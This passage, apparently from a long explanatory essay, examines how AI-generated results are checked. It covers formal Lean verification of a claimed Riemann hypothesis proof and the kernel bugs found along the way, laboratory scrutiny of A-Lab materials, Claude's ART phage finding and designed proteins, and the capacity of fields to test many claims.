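1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
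2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

Eight days later mathematicians had to answer all four about the most famous open problem in their subject.

### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum has a finite value only when the real part of the complex number *s* is above 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the trivial zeros), and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all those other zeros have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how far the prime numbers can deviate from their expected spacing. There are 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard estimate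 of that count is off by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper, only a four-page note that sketched the mathematics in fragments and about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean in 175,187 files. Alpöge admitted to not having mastered large parts of the argument.

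Most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the surprise was that anybody had a proof. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), forecasters on Metaculus were expecting one around 2035 just before the announcement. People announce proofs of the hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. Anthropic had also gone public the day before this announcement, which gave outsiders another reason to be suspicious.

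They had the entire proof on the first day, so they did not have to take Anthropic's word for it. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib maintainers declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof passes all four of Buzzard's tests.

### Whether the statement is right

Buzzard illustrates how a formal statement can go wrong with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, but any attempted proof of it would fail.

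Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is also short. In ordinary notation it says that for every complex number *s*,

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ −2(*n* + 1) for every natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The second condition excludes the trivial zeros. Since *n* starts at 0, −2(*n* + 1) starts at −2, the first trivial zero. The third condition excludes 1, where the zeta function has no true value. Mathlib has to assign one there because Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere.

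Alpöge had no part in choosing this wording. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement 16 months earlier, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it.

There was also a consistency check on the meaning. By combining Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean project, volunteers derived Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040,

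σ(*n*) < e^γ × *n* × ln ln *n*,

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and γ is about 0.577. For 10,080, for example, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,900. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that this inequality holds for all such *n* only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. It does not mention the zeta function at all, so a subtle mistake in Mathlib's definition of that function could not have made it come out right by accident.

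Other theorems are much harder to state formally. Buzzard describes an AI-generated Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

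### Whether the code compiles

Compiling a project means running Lean on every file to see whether it accepts them. Large projects need a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the machine, because AI-generated code could in principle delete files.

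Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all of Alpöge's files on the day of the announcement and reported no errors (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Dozens of other people also compiled the files, and all got an identical export, a plain list of every logical step that contains no executable code. The export is about 62 gigabytes when unpacked.

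A Lean project can compile without fully proving its theorems, because Lean lets authors write "sorry" where a proof is missing or add an axiom that assumes what they want to prove. Volunteers searched for both and found neither. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Whether it proves that statement

A dishonest or confused author could change a definition somewhere in 17 million lines so that the last theorem looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something trivial. Nobody could rule this out by reading the code. To catch this, Lean's *Comparator* takes a challenge file that contains the trusted statement without its proof, and tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement.

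In December 2025, Rute (2025) had argued on the Lean community's forum that anyone with a big claim should provide a challenge file that relies only on Mathlib, so that everyone could see what had to be proved. Volunteers wrote such a file for the Riemann hypothesis. Comparator and a second, independent tool both confirmed that Alpöge had proved the statement in it. Sutherland compared the 8,322 Mathlib files the proof depends on with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical.

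### Whether it exploits a bug

Lean's kernel is also software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan showed that the same bug let Lean prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

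More worryingly, nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language, also accepted the disproof. Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of a rival proof assistant, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed.

De Moura, who created Lean, replied that the disproof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel, and that nanoda's was already fixed in its newest version. This is a fair defence of using several kernels, as long as they are up to date and truly independent. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's own because its author carried over that part of the design. It therefore could not catch the error, just as OPERA's repeat run could not catch a fault in OPERA's own clock.

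The bugs led Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, to look for a checker that could not be made to accept a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the resulting kernel, con-leche, which has been mathematically proved never to accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche on 15 October, five weeks before Alpöge's proof. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still introduce errors, so Breitner also wrote a version in the programming language Rust, called con-ron.

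By about ten in the evening, Universal Time, on the day of the announcement, Sutherland's copy of the proof had passed these checks:

| Check | What it guards against | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | broken steps | 16:43 |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | errors missed while compiling | about 18:17 |
| Run the export through nanoda | bugs in Lean's kernel | 19:05 |
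| Run the export through con-leche | kernel bugs and flaws in Lean's logic | 21:19 |
| Compare the statements with the challenge file | altered definitions | 21:19 |
| Run every file through lean4lean | bugs in Lean's kernel | about 21:55 |

Con-leche accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in little more than three minutes. Relying on it is slightly circular, because Claude wrote most of it under Breitner's supervision and Lean's own kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. But nanoda, which Claude did not write, also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

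According to Maier, a few slow runs were still going on 22 November, and Buzzard was waiting for one of them. These runs repeated checks that other programs had already completed. Checking became much easier on 25 November, when Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version with the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a full Comparator run on this version, with six kernels, finished without an error the next day, after five hours.

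### The classical and the generalised hypothesis

Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and many people used that name for the whole result. The communities' certificate covers only the classical Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function.

The generalised version concerns similar functions in which the terms of the sum carry repeating weights. With the weights 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, the sum becomes

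1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

and its zeros reveal how the primes divide between those that leave a remainder of 1 and those that leave 3 when divided by 4. Mathematicians call these Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's code contains four theorems about them besides the classical one. Sutherland and Rubinstein each ran their checks on all five theorems, and all five passed, so the evidence that the code proves them is just as good. What the certificate adds for the classical hypothesis is the experts' assurance that the formal statement means the right thing. For the other four, Rubinstein's own explanation does that job.

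Many number theorists use the term "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a much larger family of functions. Alpöge's theorems do not cover those.

### What the check could not provide

Maier writes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those that need only the classical version became unconditional theorems as soon as the proof was certified, even though nobody could explain the proof.

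In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. Alpöge and colleagues had announced the results on 20 November. Tao put a proof about fluids without friction first because it was readable. A proof about ordinary fluids came second because its strategy was clear but the paper still needed work. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean.

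Volunteers began to work out the structure of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts. The first is an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes, valid across long ranges of numbers. The second shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would break this limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function, which is that if *s* is a non-trivial zero, so is 1 − *s*. A non-trivial zero with real part below 1/2 would therefore have a partner with real part above 1/2, which the second part rules out, so all the non-trivial zeros must have real part 1/2.

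The second and third parts use familiar methods. The first is the difficult one. For a sum over numbers up to *x*, it builds a chain of about √*x* operations called theta lifts. Alpöge credited Claude with the idea of making the chain so long. By 22 November Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, had used several AI models to draft a 265-page explanation. It reduced the first part to 13 hypotheses but proved none of them outright, relying on the Lean code for what was missing.

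Some mathematicians objected to the proof's release, including Brian Conrad of Stanford, who told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, asked whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash instead, and wrote that the work on the hypothesis could now begin. Conrad's complaint would be stronger if Alpöge had published a vast, unreadable paper and left others to check it. Releasing the proof in Lean spared them most of that work.

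A week before the announcement, Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raised a different difficulty in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because the believer has not followed the argument. That is true, but physicists who accepted the ICARUS timing without visiting Gran Sasso were in the same position. Anyone who doubts the Riemann proof can download it and run a checker on it, whereas most physicists could not check the neutrino measurement themselves.

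The check also covered only the code. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and Maier and others repeated the figure. On 23 November Alpöge admitted it was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026).

### A 940-page draft on the same day

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which was written without AI. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), Vakil wrote that Conrad had been studying the proof for months and that it was "so far looking good". They had planned to spend another year polishing it before releasing it.

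The draft was 940 pages long. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Deolalikar's readers needed days to do this, even with some of the world's best mathematicians among them. But a list of possible errors does not settle whether a proof works. Persiflage, who doubted Masullo's proof for other reasons, did not take the AI reports at face value, because ChatGPT often makes easily fixed mistakes sound serious. Someone still has to decide whether each gap is fatal, which can take months for an argument this long. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo also considers the manuscript far from ready.

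By the next day, mathematicians had accepted a proof that nobody had read in full, but they were still unsure about the one that an expert had studied for months.

### Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP

Two other famous problems were solved in the same autumn. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof shows that they do not, because under a smooth outside force the speed of the fluid can become infinite in a finite time. Lance Fortnow noted the next day in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that the proof came with a complete Lean version. This meant that checking could begin at once. By 9 October Hales was listing the result among the theorems that mathematicians had formalised.

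OpenAI also published a written proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that compares it with the Lean proof and concludes that the two do not correspond. When an AI model gets stuck translating a proof into Lean, it may find another way to prove the same theorem. The theorem is then certain, but the written argument remains unchecked, and a mathematician who reuses a step from it could repeat a mistake.

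The Lean check also could not show who deserved credit for the result. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) write in *After Math* that the announcement started a debate about how much of the result was due to people and how much to machines.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the question Deolalikar had tried to answer. It compares two quantities that a computer can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are

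determinant = *ad* − *bc* and permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

In larger grids too, the determinant and the permanent contain the same products, but the permanent has only plus signs. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that needs only about *n*³ steps for a grid with *n* rows. According to the new theorem, no such shortcut exists for the permanent, and the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. No amount of computing could test this by example, because it covers every possible method. Both companies supplied Lean versions. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reported both releases the same day in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

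### A signature scheme withdrawn in a day

An algorithm can be easier to check than a proof, because people can run it. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years without finding a serious weakness. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with a researcher for 60 hours, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

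Cryptographers measure that strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits would therefore cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of 18 billion billion. Attacks on this scale are still too slow to run in full, but cryptographers can run them on much smaller keys, check whether the forged signatures pass the public test, and work out how the number of steps grows with key size.

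HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Their decision is better evidence than an outsider's opinion would have been, because they knew the scheme best and had the most to lose by giving it up. The decision was also easy to act on because nobody was using HAWK yet.

### Correct but not new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that its model GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site lists a problem as open if Bloom does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers, some decades old, that already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

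The search was useful because Bloom had not known about those papers. Checking the solutions in Lean would not have exposed the mistake, because they were correct and the kernel can establish only that a proof is valid, not who proved the theorem first.

Checking that a result is new requires searching for an earlier one. Finding one settles the question at once, as it did for Bloom. A search that finds nothing is evidence of novelty only to the extent that it was likely to find an old paper describing the same problem in different words.

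## AI-generated claims that need a laboratory

Computers could certify the Riemann proof within a day because all the evidence was in the files. A claim about a new material or a virus takes longer to check, because somebody has to make the material or grow the virus, measure it and interpret the results. AI systems now do parts of that work, and they can misread a measurement as people do.

### A robot laboratory and its X-ray patterns

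An early example is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Software trained on published recipes chose how to make each compound, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Another program analyzed each product's X-ray pattern to check whether the product contained the intended compound.

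X-rays reflect strongly from the layers of atoms in a crystal only at certain angles θ, which satisfy

*nλ* = 2*d* sin θ,

where *λ* is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers and *n* is a whole number. The angles of the peaks therefore give the spacing of the layers, and the heights of the peaks depend on which atoms sit where. To identify a product, chemists calculate the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjust the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. As with LK-99, a similar structure may match nearly as well.

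This matters most when two metals in a compound can swap places. Calculations usually give each metal its own positions in the crystal, but in a real powder, metals such as chromium and iron often share the same positions at random. The ordered version should produce a few extra X-ray peaks, but they are faint because X-rays scatter from electrons, and chromium and iron atoms have nearly the same number (24 and 26). If the extra peaks are missing, the supposedly new compound may be a disordered mixture that chemists have known for decades.

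Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, posted objections of this kind on social media within weeks. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others in a full re-examination. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues went through all 43 products they counted in the A-Lab's work and described four common errors. They concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that software could not yet match X-ray patterns reliably and that the predictions had ignored disorder.

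Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted extra data to show that the laboratory had made the compounds, conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. His reply is a reasonable defence of the robot, but it does not support the claim that the materials were new.

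About two years after the original paper, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that they had meant the materials were new to their prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". The team had also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and referees had reviewed the results. The results for four compounds were inconclusive, and the team removed a fifth compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. That leaves 36 successes in 57 attempts, or 63% instead of 71%.

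The critics were therefore right about novelty, but the reanalysis supports most of the A-Lab's identifications. The critics based their objections on the published diffraction patterns, without repeating the syntheses. Checking the four doubtful compounds requires another kind of measurement, such as neutron diffraction. Neutrons scatter from nuclei instead of electrons, so researchers can often use them to distinguish metals that they cannot distinguish with X-rays.

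### Repeats beside an enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had found an unfamiliar set of genes in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The agents were copies of Claude that work through a task on their own.

The agents' only instruction was to look for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins in 949 sessions over 21.5 hours. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

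One AI agent, reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced units, each about 200 DNA letters long.

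The row of repeats resembles part of CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a similar row stores short sequences that guide an enzyme to the DNA it should cut. But ART has none of the genes for CRISPR's proteins, and nobody has shown that it edits anything.

Anyone with access to the public databases can check that the repeats exist, count them and see whether the same three parts appear together in other phages. Chance is not a plausible explanation. DNA has four letters, so two random stretches of only 20 letters match exactly about once in

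4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

tries, and ART's repeats follow one another at regular intervals. Some of the evidence that the phage uses them is public too. In published data on a *Staphylococcus* phage, short RNAs copied from the row made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection.

Finding out what those RNAs do requires experiments. Yoon and colleagues have not shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that it works on the RNAs. This work could take years. Biologists had known since 2020 that a related system called DRT2 protects bacteria against phages, but they worked out how only in 2024.

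*Recent Advances in the Molecular Mechanisms of Bacterial Anti‐Phage Defence Systems*, a 2026 review, describes one group's experiments. The researchers pulled the enzyme out of bacteria and identified the RNA and DNA attached to it. When they infected the bacteria, the amount of copied DNA rose sharply. They then altered the RNA piece by piece and found four regions that the bacteria needed for protection.

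*Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA* (Wilkinson, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that the enzyme copies a piece of RNA over and over into one long strand of DNA. The joined copies form a new gene, which makes a toxic protein that stops the infection but sacrifices the cell. This mechanism would have been very hard to guess from the layout of the genes, so ART's resemblance to CRISPR is weak evidence about what ART does.

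Outside experts have commented on ART, but the only new laboratory experiments reported so far are Anthropic's. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and a co-author of the DRT2 paper, read the preprint and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Anthropic still described ART's function as unknown when it revised its announcement on 28 October, five weeks after the first version.

### "Essentially the same finding"

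Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that ART was not new. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and the Copenhagen team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons" because they occur in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, but it had not published any of this.

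Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Mestre's view that the two discoveries are "essentially the same finding". Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and worried that Anthropic might have used such material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and did not let its biologists see them. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberate copying and thinks a likelier explanation is that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

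Anthropic's documents partly support that suspicion. According to its announcement, the scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work, but its technical report describes a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis" while Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

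Some evidence also suggests that Claude noticed the repeats for itself. Yoon and colleagues report that it examined the DNA directly in the session transcripts, and they trace its response to signals inside the model that react to repeated DNA. But a model that had already learned about the arrays might also have examined the DNA, and outsiders cannot inspect those signals.

If Mestre is right, the Copenhagen work is the closest thing to an independent confirmation that ART exists. But Claude would then not have been the first to find it, much as GPT-5's solutions to the Erdős problems were correct but already known. Publishing dated drafts could establish who saw the repeats first, but finding out whether Claude had learned about them from the Copenhagen team would take an outside audit of the training data.

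### Proteins made to order

A designed protein is much easier to test than a discovered one because its designer has already said what it should do. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports on small proteins designed to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Claude designed them with existing specialist software in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

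Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, or about 27%, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic gives as typical. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. If every design had a 27% chance of binding, testing ten would give a

1 − 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 96%

chance of finding at least one that worked. Laboratories can test all ten at once, so a low success rate causes much less trouble here than it did for cold fusion.

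Success rates varied widely between targets. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, was confirmed to bind. If each design had the average 27% chance of success, the probability of 90 failures would be less than one in a trillion, so the designs for that target must have been much worse than average. Anthropic also left out a sixteenth target because its molecules clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately, which could have made bad designs look like good ones.

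The measurements were independent in that Anthropic did not make them, but it chose the targets, ordered the tests and published the results. It plans further tests to confirm the numbers. Most of the targets were standard ones with plenty of earlier research to draw on. The claim is easy to test again because a protein's sequence specifies it completely. Anthropic released its prompts and data, so a sceptical laboratory could order the same proteins without guessing anything.

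A team led by Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, tested its own AI designs. According to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*, the team designed a version of TnpB, a small enzyme that uses an RNA guide to find and cut DNA. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI-designed proteins could expand the CRISPR genome-editing toolkit* reports that the designed enzymes worked at least as well as natural ones, despite having substantially different sequences. The journal *Science* published the work in July 2026. Peer review helps check the reasoning, but referees do not normally repeat the experiments.

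### Ideas tested by partners and by their makers

AI systems also propose explanations and treatments. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to June 2026, found that such ideas often look weaker once tested. Two well-known proposals from 2025 passed a first test, though neither test was run by a sceptical outsider.

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. Its top-ranked answer, produced within two days, was that the DNA picks up tails from several kinds of phage and so can enter several kinds of bacteria. Penadés's group had reached the same answer after years of experiments but had not published it.

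This was a good test in one respect, because the AI's answer could not have influenced the experiments. But the group was working with Google as an early tester, and a 2023 paper from the group had already shown that these pieces of DNA take phage tails, which left the system only the last step. Penadés also chose a question that he knew had a good answer, so the system's success is weak evidence of how often its other hypotheses would be right.

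In May 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced results from an AI system called Robin. Robin looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and decided what to test next. It chose ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, and the drug made the cells clear more debris.

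The project took about two and a half months, but FutureHouse both built Robin and tested its suggestions. Another laboratory could buy ripasudil and repeat the cell experiment fairly quickly, but only a trial in patients can test whether the drug protects sight.

### What made these tests quick or slow

Cheap materials, full recipes and clear signs sped up tests of earlier physics claims, and they matter just as much when the claim comes from an AI system.

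| Claim | Who tested it | What helped | What got in the way | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab made 41 new materials | outside chemists | published X-ray patterns | ordered and disordered crystals look alike | weeks to the objection, about two years to the correction |
| ART's repeats exist | anyone can | public DNA data, clear pattern | very little | hours, in principle |
| What ART does | Anthropic so far | known DNA sequence | no agreed sign to look for | still open |
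| Claude's proteins bind | firms Anthropic hired | complete recipe, clear sign | most designs fail | weeks |
| How DNA spreads between bacteria | Google's partner | experiments already done | answer unpublished | two days to match it |
| Ripasudil helps eye cells | FutureHouse | drug already on sale | cells are a poor guide to patients | about two and a half months |

Only the A-Lab's critics chose to test a claim without the developer's involvement, and they reached by far the most negative conclusion. One case cannot show that the other claims would fare as badly, but it is a reason to give less weight to successes that developers or their partners report.

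### Which waits AI can shorten

Some laboratory delays come from scheduling rather than the chemistry or biology. One contract laboratory finished its report on a drug-like molecule four days after its first measurement, although the hands-on processing took only minutes, because samples wait their turn and other work comes up. Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from those measurements. Claude identified the peaks in one set of data in 23 minutes and calculated the molecule's purity from another in 19. It got 96.4%, and the laboratory got 96.33%.

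Faster analysis is useful only if it is correct. Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared after a chemical test, then checked its work and found that only two had. The A-Lab's software made mistakes that people outside the project had to find.

Designing proteins faster also has a limited effect on the total time. Suppose design takes six weeks and laboratory testing takes four, so that each round takes 70 days. If AI cuts the design time to two days, a round takes

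2 + 28 = 30 days,

which is 2.3 times as fast. Making the design instantaneous would save only two more days. After that, the only way to speed up a round is to speed up the laboratory.

Robots can work through the night and run many samples side by side, but they cannot speed up every step. The LK-99 recipe needs about 82 hours of heating, and would need just as long if an AI had proposed it. Many bacteria divide in less than an hour, so a phage experiment can be finished in a day. Human cells often take about a day to divide, and growing enough of them for an experiment can take weeks.

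Animal tests take even longer. For a drug that people will take for years, regulators usually want six months of safety tests in rats and up to nine months in another species, and tests of whether the drug causes cancer can last two years. Human trials follow. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a consultancy, no drug discovered by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by August 2026.

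Money can shorten some trials. Suppose a trial has to record 300 heart attacks to show whether a drug prevents them, and 2% of the patients have one each year. With 5,000 patients, it would take

300 ÷ (5,000 × 0.02) = 3 years.

With 15,000 patients it would take one year, plus the time needed to recruit them. But a side effect that appears only after five years would not show up in a one-year trial, however many patients were enrolled.

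## What happens when many surprising claims arrive at once

Even a test that takes a few weeks uses people and equipment. Physicists had enough of both to test cold fusion, OPERA's neutrinos and LK-99, because those claims came 22 and 12 years apart and each had the attention of a whole field. If such claims became common, most would have to wait or go untested.

### How many claims a field can test

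Suppose that testing one claim takes 30 laboratories three weeks each, or 90 laboratory-weeks. That is generous by the standard of LK-99, on which only about ten groups published experiments in the first three weeks. Suppose also that a field has 300 suitable laboratories, and that each gives 5% of its time to testing other people's surprising claims. In a year they can supply

300 × 52 × 0.05 = 780 laboratory-weeks,

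which is enough for 780 ÷ 90 ≈ 8.7 claims, or about nine. All of these inputs are guesses, so it helps to change them one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Claims tested per year |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| 10 laboratories per claim instead of 30 | 26 |
| One week per laboratory instead of three | 26 |
| 10% of each laboratory's time instead of 5% | 17 |
| 1% of each laboratory's time | 1.7 |
| 1,000 laboratories in the field instead of 300 | 29 |
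| 100 laboratories in the field | 2.9 |

If all four guesses were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the answer could be as low as one claim every two years or as high as about 140 a year. The calculation also assumes that any laboratory can test any claim, but only three other detectors at Gran Sasso could time CERN's neutrinos, so hundreds of extra laboratories would not have helped test OPERA's claim.

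A field could get through many more claims if it didn't put all 30 laboratories on each one at once. Take the figures used earlier for a competent laboratory, which reports success 80% of the time when an effect is real and 2% of the time when it is not. Three laboratories go first, and the other 27 join in only if at least one of the three sees the effect. The chance that a false claim gets that far is

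1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

A false claim then takes an average of 9 + 0.059 × 81 ≈ 13.8 laboratory-weeks, so the field can handle about 57 a year instead of nine. All three laboratories would miss a real effect only 0.8% of the time.

This screening works badly for effects that appear only some of the time. If 15% of palladium cathodes produced excess heat and each of the three laboratories tested one, all of them would miss the effect 61% of the time, even with perfect instruments. Somebody would also have to persuade the other 27 laboratories to wait, and in August 2023 nobody was in a position to do that.

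### How fast the volume is growing

Mathematicians already face many claims at once. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results in August 2026. By 21 September, a model that OpenAI had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Torres relays a later count of 377 results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

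People found mistakes at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two other papers depended on. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 others. Those 17 papers are 2.4% of the 722, but this figure includes only mistakes found in four days. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in frontier mathematics.

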